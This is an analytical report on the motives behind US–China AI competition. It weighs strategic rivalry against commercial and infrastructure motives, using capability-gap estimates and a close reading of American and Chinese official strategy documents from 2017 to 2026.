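# What Drives US–China Competition in AI: Strategic Rivalry, Commercial Gain and Infrastructure Investment

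## What are the competing explanations, and how can they be told apart?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials, executives and journalists often call the contest between them a race. Some mean that the two states fear each other's power. Others mean that companies want customers, or that governments want growth, power stations and data centres and would want them even if the other country did not exist. The difference matters because a government that fears a rival will accept losses to stay ahead of it, whereas a company seeking revenue will sell to that rival if the law allows.

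### Who is competing

In both countries, companies rather than the government build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the Chinese developers are technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok) and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens in China.

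Training and running these models takes computing power, or *compute*, mostly from specialised chips. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about careers and AI risk, says the US has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips is called *capital expenditure*, or *capex*. Much of the American capex comes from *hyperscalers*, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet that run very large cloud data centres. China makes narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer uses, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

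Local authorities and investors also take part in the competition, and neither group simply follows national loyalties. About 80% of the contest for Chinese industrial support takes place at the local level, Richard Gray and Michael Gary write in the same paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They also count 286 Chinese companies with shares on American exchanges. Investors on both sides are betting on future revenue. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and had reached $65 billion by July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking valuations of a trillion dollars each for their stock-market debuts, according to *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), the Mexican newspaper El Financiero's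 version of a Bloomberg Businessweek survey.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to eight months. The longest record is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, which combines many tests into one measure. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, based on models released up to December 2025. For 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. By December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated the gap at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours at six and a half. Some of these estimates probably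 use the same public tests, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

Most other figures that seem to conflict with these measure something else. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, but that is a gap in performance, not time. Scores are close when a test is easy for every good model. In CAISI's tables, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school-competition mathematics problems where Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%; on a test of writing software exploits, the scores were 21.4% and 57.2%. The size of the performance gap therefore depends on the test. Another figure, four months, comes from a different Epoch AI comparison, between closed models and *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, but so do some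 developers elsewhere.

How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with other leading models depends on the measure. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general ranking of text models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American governments, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. It was cheaper than Anthropic's Fable 5 when Businessweek asked seven models to build the same website for a fictional coffee shop. Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Fable 5 cost $48.99, and most of the seven models produced a fully working site.

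China's position in AI depends partly on American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate homegrown capability (domestic chips, talent and data) from capability derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese models would lag by 13 to 14 months without this US-derived capability. That estimate is much less certain than the measured lag because it describes a hypothetical situation. The measured lag may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months and cites export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, here advanced chips and chipmaking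 tools) and a crackdown on distillation.

### Three explanations

*Strategic rivalry* is competition in which each state seeks power or security relative to the other and accepts economic loss for it. The last condition matters most, because almost any government would like more power if it lost nothing by gaining it. *Two Loops* (2026), by researchers at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives the most prominence to this explanation and describes a contest that will shape "the global balance of power for decades". So does Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs written in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry. Späth argues that good-enough AI will do for most countries, but that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post".

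The *commercial motive* is the aim of firms and investors to earn revenue or market share, whoever the competitor is. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, a column on President Trump's declaration that America would win the race, puts this explanation most sharply. It calls the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds" and traces the "beat China" message largely to the industry.

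The *infrastructure motive* is a government's desire for power plants, grids, data centres, jobs or growth that it would want even without a rival. Gray and Gary at CSIS come closest to ranking it first. They link the American build-out to hopes of productivity growth, and China's targeted spending to a wish to spread gains through the whole economy. But they write mainly about growth and finance, and treat the two countries as competitors throughout.

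The *race narrative* is the claim that the two countries are competing for a prize in AI that only one can win. It is a belief or slogan that people with any of these motives can use, rather than a motive itself. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the narrative and traces it to the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, with its "single finish line and a single victor". Those who expect one decisive prize often mean *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

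### What each explanation leads one to expect

These events are too recent for historians to have full access to what ministers and chief executives told each other, so most of the evidence is public. It consists of the goals officials state in documents, the money and its terms, and the order of events. The table sets out what one would expect to find if one motive were the main driver.

| If the main cause is... | Prize named in documents | Who pays, and on what terms | Event just before a policy change |
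|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic rivalry | A lead over a named state; military or intelligence advantage; denying the rival a capability | The state, or firms that it forces to give up sales; the payer accepts a loss or a poor return | A move by the rival: a strong new model, a home-made chip, a military deployment |
| Commercial motive | Customers, exports, market share, lower costs | Private investors who expect a return; firms willing to sell to the rival | Lobbying, a competitor's price cut, a lost market, a fundraising round |
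| Infrastructure motive | Power, grids, jobs, growth, regional development | Governments, utilities and local authorities, through loans, land, tax breaks and permits that other industries can get too | A power shortage, an economic slump, a new budget or five-year plan |

Financial evidence separates the explanations best, because accepting a loss is a stronger sign of motive than making a statement. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) distinguishes three ideas of victory, each implying a different policy on exporting chips and models. A government that expects a war fought with AI will keep its technology from other countries. One that wants economic supremacy will sell as widely as it can, as an oil exporter would, and will find export controls unattractive. One that wants a sphere of influence will approve sales on conditions that tie buyers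 to itself and shut its adversary out.

The selling strategy is hard to classify under the definitions above. A state that wants its companies to outsell Chinese ones is pursuing relative gains, but it gives up nothing by doing so, and the companies would pursue the sales anyway. Such a policy therefore counts as strategic rivalry only where the government gives something up for it, for example by subsidising exports below cost or turning away a profitable buyer. This condition is strict, and some trade scholars would draw the line elsewhere, but without it every export drive would count as strategic rivalry.

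A policy's timing is weaker evidence of its motive than it looks. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a claimed training cost of $6 million. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The release was both a move by a rival state and a price shock from a competitor, so a policy that followed it fits two rows of the table equally well. Officials can also respond sincerely to a Chinese advance that the measurements do not show. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, while talk of China "catching up" continued.

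### Four questions for an official document

The same tests can be put to a single text, such as a strategy, an executive order or a five-year plan:

1. **Which rival do the authors name?** They may name a state, a ruling party, foreign companies in general, or nobody. A text without a named rival is not proof of innocence, since Chinese and American drafters have different habits about naming adversaries.
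2. **What is the prize?** Military advantage, market share and cheap electricity are different goals, even under one heading about leadership.
3. **What instrument do the authors choose?** A ban on sales to one country needs that country to explain it. Faster permits for every kind of power plant do not.
4. **Who gains, and who bears the cost?** This is the question that authors are least likely to answer themselves.

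Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to repress dissidents and strengthen its army, and that Chinese labs have kept up by exploiting loopholes in export controls and copying American models through distillation. The paper describes China as a rival and a security threat, so the natural remedies are tighter controls and a stop to the copying. These would benefit the American public if Anthropic is right, and they would benefit Anthropic in either case, because they would hurt the labs that undercut its prices. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, took a cynical view of American labs generally, telling Axios in July 2026 that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. His point is fair, but it cannot settle the matter, because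 a company can profit from a true warning.

### Why motives are hard to infer

One policy can serve several motives at once. In October 2026 El Financiero raised the possibility that the Trump administration would ban Chinese AI models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase had all adopted such models, and a San Francisco start-up called Polsia had cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to one from Shanghai. A ban would impose costs on firms like these, as one would expect if strategic rivalry were the motive. It would also send their business to American labs shortly before those labs' stock-market debuts. The test of economic loss therefore has to take account of who loses, because a policy can cost the country money while benefiting the companies that asked for it.

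Officials give reasons to justify policies as well as to explain them, and the same estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models can be used to support opposite policies. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that every month counted. ChinaTalk starts from nearly the same number and concludes that America could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. The choice between these policies therefore depends on something other than the size of the gap, such as a fear, an interest or a theory about where AI is heading. The reasons in published plans are also shaped by people whose job is to persuade Congress, voters or a finance ministry. When a plan cites the Chinese threat to support building a power line, that may be the true reason or the argument most likely to get the line approved.

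Phrases like "Washington wants" or "Beijing wants" can hide the different motives within each country. AI Frontiers describes American factions that still compete for control of each decision, with commercial and strategic interests pulling export policy in different directions, and finds China undecided as well. A security official, a commerce secretary and a governor can back the same measure for three unrelated reasons. In China, a city that subsidises an AI firm may be responding to Beijing's call for national strength, or competing with other cities for jobs and tax revenue. Rivalry can also grow out of measures that nobody meant as hostile, because one state's precautions alarm the other, a problem scholars call a security dilemma.

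A hyperscaler might build a data centre in the American countryside by borrowing against expected rents from business customers. The county wants the tax revenue, and the local utility wants a large, steady buyer. One tenant is an AI developer whose chatbot writes emails and computer code, and the armed forces also use the same model. Anthropic's Claude, for example, together with software from the data company Palantir, powered the Pentagon system that helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026, according to Späth. A Chinese analyst could reasonably see the building as a military asset, while its owner could just as reasonably see it as real estate.

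Usage figures offer some evidence of why such a building exists. Späth reports that the system's daily usage peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small chunks of text in which AI firms measure usage, and that this equals the daily output of around 80,000 heavy civilian users. ChatGPT alone has more than 760 million weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours. The comparison is rough, since it sets heavy users of one product against all users of another, but the military share of the load is clearly tiny. Investors would have built the capacity without it. The military's later use of the capacity is therefore poor evidence that it was built for military reasons. An army contract signed before construction would be better evidence, and a government paying for capacity that no commercial customer wanted would be stronger still.

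## What do US official documents say the competition is for?

Since 2017 American officials have repeatedly said that the country must lead in AI, but their stated reasons have changed. Under Joe Biden the main goal was a military and technological advantage over China. Under Donald Trump since 2025 it has been "global dominance", which his officials measure largely by how much of the world uses American technology. Military advantage nevertheless remained a goal in official documents, and it became prominent again in August 2026.

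### Keeping a lead, 2017 to 2024

The law requires each administration to publish a National Security Strategy, and Trump's first, in December 2017, focused on China. Its main author was Nadia Schadlow, then deputy national security adviser. The strategy called China and Russia "revisionist powers", according to Wikipedia's *National Security Strategy (United States)*. AI was only one item in a list of emerging technologies. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay on security and industrial policy, argues that the strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, and that its drafters blamed that rise on China's access to American innovation. Tariffs on Chinese goods followed, and Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. American importers and agencies bore part of the cost,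 as one would expect if the motive were strategic rivalry, though Trump also wanted the tariffs to correct a trade imbalance.

AI became central to official US accounts of the competition in 2021, with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and urged Congress to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies all sell cloud services to the government.

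This membership probably helps explain why the commissioners saw so little conflict between what the Pentagon needed and what the technology industry wanted, but it does not show that they wrote the report for their employers. Phenomenal World quotes Schmidt in 2022 arguing that some technological separation from China was necessary but should not "go so far as to harm US interests".

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, is the fullest statement of the older aim of the competition, which is security. Announcing it to an audience of military officers, his national security adviser said America was in "an age of strategic competition" and needed new capabilities, tools and doctrine so that AI would work for the country "and not against us" (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He also spoke of mobilising partners and managing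 AI's risks. In this account, the government is the main customer for AI.

### From a lead to dominance, 2025

Trump signed his order on American leadership in AI on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. It commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (reprinted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). The order's opening identifies no foreign rival (Federal Register, 2025). The obstacles it describes are domestic: earlier American policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and AI systems with "ideological bias". Trump signed the order four days before the DeepSeek shock hit Nvidia's shares, so that shock cannot explain the word "dominance".

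The order also told the president's advisers to write a plan within 180 days. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", on 23 July. On its first page, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. According to the plan's introduction, reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The introduction does not spell out the steps, but the likely argument is familiar from other software markets. Developers build for the system that most people use, their products draw in more users, and the system's owner ends up setting the technical rules for everyone else.

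The website for the White House's *AI Action Plan* repeats the sentence but refers to "economic and security benefits", without the word "military". One word is weak evidence, but the difference suggests that the drafters saw the benefits of winning as broad enough to describe differently to different readers.

This reasoning makes exports part of the race. On the day the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, Trump signed an order promoting exports of the *American AI stack*, the government's term for American chips, cloud services, models and applications sold as a package. He also signed orders on faster permits for data centres and on "woke AI" in government. None of the three orders restricted China. The plan does include restrictions, such as tighter enforcement of controls on chips and the closing of loopholes in controls on chipmaking tools, but it also calls for America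 to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world".

The summary lists 30 policy headings, one of which names China ("Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies"). Three others, on export controls and on getting allies to adopt similar protections, clearly aim to deny technology to rivals. Two more cover AI adoption in the Defense Department and secure data centres for military and intelligence use. Most of the rest, including worker training, scientific datasets, permits and the electricity grid, would make sense even if China had no AI industry. This count is a rough guide, since a single export rule can matter more than ten training schemes, but the contents are still much less about China than the title suggests.

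Some domestic sections of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), read here in AGORA's unofficial copy, also mention foreign rivals. The plan supports open-weight models partly because startups can use them flexibly, and adds that such models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Its section on AI adoption asks the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to compare their use of AI with that of competitors and adversaries, and to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. On electricity, the plan contrasts American capacity, stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapidly growing grid.

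In November 2025 Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and the government's laboratories to speed up science. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to the Energy Department (2025), which leads the programme, the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science. That goal is much more civilian than the Manhattan Project's, and a government could want it without any rival. The gap between the language and the goal is wider here than in any other document in this section.

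### Two strategies that pull in different directions

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), Trump's second, came out in December. It lists five core interests abroad, one of which is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". The Asia chapter is headed "Win the Economic Future, Prevent Military Confrontation", and a subheading calls economics "the ultimate stakes". The strategy calls for trade with China to be balanced and restricted to non-sensitive goods, and expresses hope for a "genuinely mutually advantageous" relationship. It also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination", less than five months after the same White House announced a race for global dominance. The rejection may cover only military domination, but the document does not make that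 distinction.

Trivium China's *Washington reframes competition with China in latest national security strategy* (2025) concludes that the administration now treats the competition as economic and technological rather than as a clash of political systems, and no longer ranks China as its main foreign policy challenge. The strategy does not mention the AI race with China, as Wilner (2025) pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Trump softens his stance on China*. It does list military AI, along with the energy needed to run it, among the fields that will "decide the future of military power".

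Comparing the 2017 and 2025 strategies is the best test of whether the stated aim of the competition changed, because both are the same type of document issued under the same president. The 2017 strategy treated China's access to American innovation as the problem. The 2025 strategy claims credit for winning the Gulf states over to American AI, and it tells every US official in the Western Hemisphere that part of the job is "to help American companies compete and succeed". The comparison is imperfect because different people wrote the two documents. Schadlow's 2017 strategy went through a well-regarded process across government, whereas an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the 2025 text was drafted without consultation and is as likely to be forgotten as to be seen as foundational. The same analyst warns that a crisis over Taiwan could quickly make great-power competition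 the main driver of American policy again.

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, was the first with that title since 1995, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. It makes "AI and autonomy" one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea and space forces. The strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in AI, which it describes as rapidly evolving. The White House may think a large lead in military AI would be hard to keep.

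The drafters also say more about AGI than the earlier strategies did. They write that approaching or achieving it "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats", and they want America to lead so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not take it by surprise. They accept that mutual restraint sometimes serves American interests, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but they do not propose a similar agreement for AI.

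US official documents usually refer to "potential adversaries", but they name China when they discuss investment. They accuse Beijing of *military-civil fusion*, a strategy of steering private business towards national technological and military aims. In response, they set out plans to widen restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, while acknowledging that overseas investment "offers returns to U.S. investors". The documents rarely admit the cost of a policy they recommend, so this is better evidence of strategic rivalry than their repeated references to winning.

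The table applies the four questions from the previous section to all eight documents. The last column is mostly inferred, because the drafters rarely discuss costs.

| Document | Rival | Stated prize | Main instruments | Who gains, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2017 | China and Russia, "revisionist powers" | Military and economic strength | Protection of technology; tariffs followed | Domestic producers gain; importers pay |
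| AI commission report, 2021 | China | The lead in AI, especially for defence | Federal research money | Laboratories and suppliers gain; taxpayers pay |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Strategic competitors | Security advantage, with the risks under control | AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies; work with partners | Security agencies gain; taxpayers pay |
| Leadership order, January 2025 | None; earlier US policies are the obstacle | "Global AI dominance" | Repeal of existing policies | AI developers gain; people who relied on the old rules lose |
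| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Adversaries"; China on the grid and on global governance | "Global dominance" through the largest AI ecosystem | Deregulation, permits, exports, tighter export controls | Developers, chipmakers and utilities gain; chipmakers lose some sales |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | None by name in its statement of purpose | "Global technology dominance"; faster science | Government laboratories and computing | Researchers gain; taxpayers pay |
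| National Security Strategy, December 2025 | China, mostly as an economic competitor | American technology and standards used worldwide | Trade terms, help for exporters, military deterrence | Exporters gain; allies spend more on defence |
| Science and technology strategy, August 2026 | "Potential adversaries"; China on investment | Battlefield advantage; protection from surprise | Research priorities, security rules, investment limits | The armed forces gain; some investors give up returns |

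### What officials mean by winning

American officials measure victory in at least two ways. One is the lead in model quality, counted in months, which David Sacks used when he argued that every month counted. The other is how much of the world uses American technology. In 2025 Sacks described winning as most of the world running on American chips and models. He also described the Action Plan in more general terms, as a roadmap for leading in innovation, infrastructure and global partnerships, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government.

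In the White House (2025) press release for the plan, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also defined success by how widely American technology is used. He called winning "non-negotiable" and said the goal was that "the world continues to run on American technology". The word "continues" implies that the United States already holds this market position and wants to keep it.

Selling chips to China helps the United States on one measure and hurts it on the other, since each sale adds a user of American technology but also helps a rival lab. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put users first. According to Phenomenal World, he told CNBC that the administration wanted to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Former officials from Trump's first term, who also wanted America to win the AI race, wrote to Lutnick to protest that resuming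 sales of one Nvidia chip endangered the country's "economic and military edge".

Lutnick's version contains a strategic idea, since a rival that depends on American chips is easier to pressure. But Nvidia also wanted the sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally lobbied Trump to allow them. Since the United States gives up no income by selling, the policy looks more commercial than strategic, although a government that cared only about power might choose it too.

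Trump's own statements are less clear about what the competition is for. In September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was leading China and everyone else, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The slogan leaves the prize undefined, which may be part of its appeal, because people with military, commercial or infrastructure interests can all repeat it.

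### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The clearest official description of the competition as a race to a single goal came from outside the White House. According to Rendall and colleagues, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in its 2024 report that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission cannot make policy itself. If Congress had adopted the proposal, it would have been unusually strong evidence of strategic rivalry, because the state would have paid whether or not customers wanted the result.

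No published document since then sets up such a programme. The Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project but directs the money to science, and the Action Plan calls for government to create conditions in which "private sector-led innovation can flourish". The August 2026 strategy goes further, telling agencies to spend where they can complement private investment and to act mainly as a customer for technologies close to the market. A secret programme would not appear in any of these texts, but one on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

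Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that think tanks kept recommending an AGI Manhattan Project after Trump took office, although they judged his administration more sceptical about AGI than Biden's. The commission's own 2025 report included a similar national goal for quantum computing, with a 2030 deadline. *Two Loops*, by the commission's researchers, still puts the global balance of power first, so the commission has not moved as far towards the language of markets as the White House has.

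### How far to trust the documents

The Action Plan was written partly to win support. Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office, drafted most of it, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The administration launched it at an event called "Winning the AI Race", hosted by the All-In podcast, which Sacks helped to found, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a network of technology and defence figures. Soon afterwards the White House published a page of praise from companies, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). In it the chip designer Arm welcomes faster construction of data centres and exports of the AI stack, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box likes the "clear" mission to win the race. These firms would have welcomed the plan's deregulation, permits and help with exports under almost any title.

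This weakens the slogans as evidence more than it weakens the rest of the text. An executive order binds federal agencies, so the measures in it are actions as well as arguments. The 2025 National Security Strategy also does not use the race narrative, though one would expect to find it throughout official documents if it were only a way to sell policies.

Some of the apparent shift from Biden to Trump comes from comparing a security memorandum with a plan written largely for business. When Trump's staff wrote a strategy for the security agencies in August 2026, they put the battlefield first, as Biden's had. That strategy covered only technology with a direct bearing on national security, so its military emphasis is partly a matter of scope. The change between the two National Security Strategies is less easily explained by a difference in audience. So is the order to promote exports of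 the stack, which had no close counterpart among Biden's main AI documents.

Interviews can help show whether officials believed what they published. In January 2025, days before he left office, Jake Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. This matches his speech to the officers three months earlier. According to The Wire China, the goal of reaching AGI before China was reportedly behind part of Biden's policy, including the chip export controls that began in October 2022 and the diffusion rule, which limited other countries' access to American AI technology.

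These accounts suggest that fear of a rival was a sincere motive, but they are limited evidence. Sullivan knew that Axios would publish what he told it, and he was defending his record to an incoming administration that might undo it. He also spoke for the security staff, the people in government least likely to describe AI as an export business. Comparable testimony from the Trump administration would have to come from several departments, because Lutnick, Rubio and Sacks each had different reasons to want America to win.

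## What do Chinese official documents say, and is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chinese official texts strongly support the claim that China wants to lead the world in AI. They offer only weak support for the claim that it wants to reach AGI before the United States, and hardly any for the claim that it wants to keep AGI from everyone else. American commentators often conflate these three aims, but a government could hold any one of them without the others.

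### Leadership in AI, 2017 to 2026

China's goal of leading in AI dates from July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan describes AI as both "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development". It calls for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also sets targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030. It sets no comparable target for military strength or for a lead over the United States.

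The plan names no single rival. It says that "the world's major developed countries" are using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and that China lags them in basic theory, high-end chips and talent. One of its principles is "market-dominant" development, in which companies choose the technical route and the government plans, regulates and supports. The plan also calls for using AI to help with an ageing population, pollution, medical care and the maintenance of social stability. Even so, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan.

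Xi Jinping's most important recent statement on AI came on 25 April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks to hear an expert on one subject, and only one earlier session, in October 2018, was about AI. ChinaTalk counts the official summary among the "precious few utterances" on AI that come directly from Xi. According to the summary, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told his colleagues to "win superiority in the field of AI" and to master high-end chips and basic software. The summary does not mention AGI or the United States.

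Xi's speech still alludes to the United States, because American export controls withhold high-end chips. Chinese leaders have also pressed AI labs to use domestic hardware, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). Domestic chips are generally less capable than Nvidia's, so the labs lose commercially for the sake of national security. That loss makes the pressure better evidence of strategic rivalry than anything in the speech, although the motive looks defensive. The commission adds that the leadership has not pressed labs in the same way over distilling other companies' models. Beijing probably worries more about supplies that Washington can cut off than about whether Chinese models are original.

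Four months after Xi's speech, the State Council published its most detailed programme for AI, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus. The programme focuses on *diffusion*, the spread of AI use through an economy. The State Council tells ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation, with tasks that include crop breeding, elder care, housekeeping services and the handling of public tenders. The target is a "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but the document does not explain how officials should measure it. A follow-up text, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET),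 extends the initiative to factories, where officials plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities to 2030, on 12 March 2026. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, points out that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the planners write that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever" and complain of "hegemony and power politics", a standard Chinese phrase for American conduct. They are equally frank about weak demand, local government debt, the property market and an ageing population. Their answer is to keep "economic development as our central task" and "focus on managing our own affairs well".

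Readers of the plan disagree about how much it focuses on AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other fields. It quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who says the mood of Chinese science officials has changed from five years earlier, when they mainly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one index that month. Both readings can be right, since a government can promise large sums for technology in general and still be cautious about what AI will do.

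The table covers the same four questions for these texts as the previous section did for the American ones. The last column is again mostly inferred.

| Document | Rival | Stated prize | Main instruments | Who gains, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation plan, July 2017 | "Major developed countries" | World leadership by 2030; a 1 trillion yuan industry; national security | Research programmes, training, standards, support for firms | AI firms and researchers gain; taxpayers pay |
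| Politburo session, April 2025 | None | "Superiority" in AI; independence in chips and software | Basic research, procurement, tax policy, computing infrastructure | Domestic chipmakers gain; taxpayers and chip users pay |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | None | Growth; wide use of AI in the economy and public services | Adoption targets, shared data, test sites, open-source projects, state funds | AI suppliers and users gain; state investors carry some of the risk |
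| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Hegemony and power politics"; no state named in the chapter on China's situation | Growth; technological self-reliance; "strategic initiative" | Research on key technologies; supply of computing power, algorithms and data | Domestic technology firms gain; taxpayers pay |

China has aimed to lead in AI for almost a decade, and there is little reason to doubt that the aim is sincere. To its planners, leading means having a large industry, wide use of AI and a supply chain that foreigners cannot cut. China would want much of this even without an American rival, because it needs new sources of growth. The clearest exception is self-reliance in chips, which would matter far less if nobody were withholding them. The 2017 plan and the Five-Year Plan also include national defence, but as one purpose among several.

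### One clause about general AI

The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, or something close to it, once. A sentence on new technology encourages innovation in multimodal systems (which handle text, images and sound together), AI agents, AI in physical bodies such as robots, and groups of cooperating machines, and ends with a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. A contributor to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the mention takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

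How much the clause means depends partly on translation. The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and *tongyong* is an everyday word for something with many uses. Transformer argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the closer translation and that the term is less loaded than its English counterpart. A reply in the same online discussion also makes this point and adds that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. If the term means versatile AI, there is nothing dramatic about a government exploring it.

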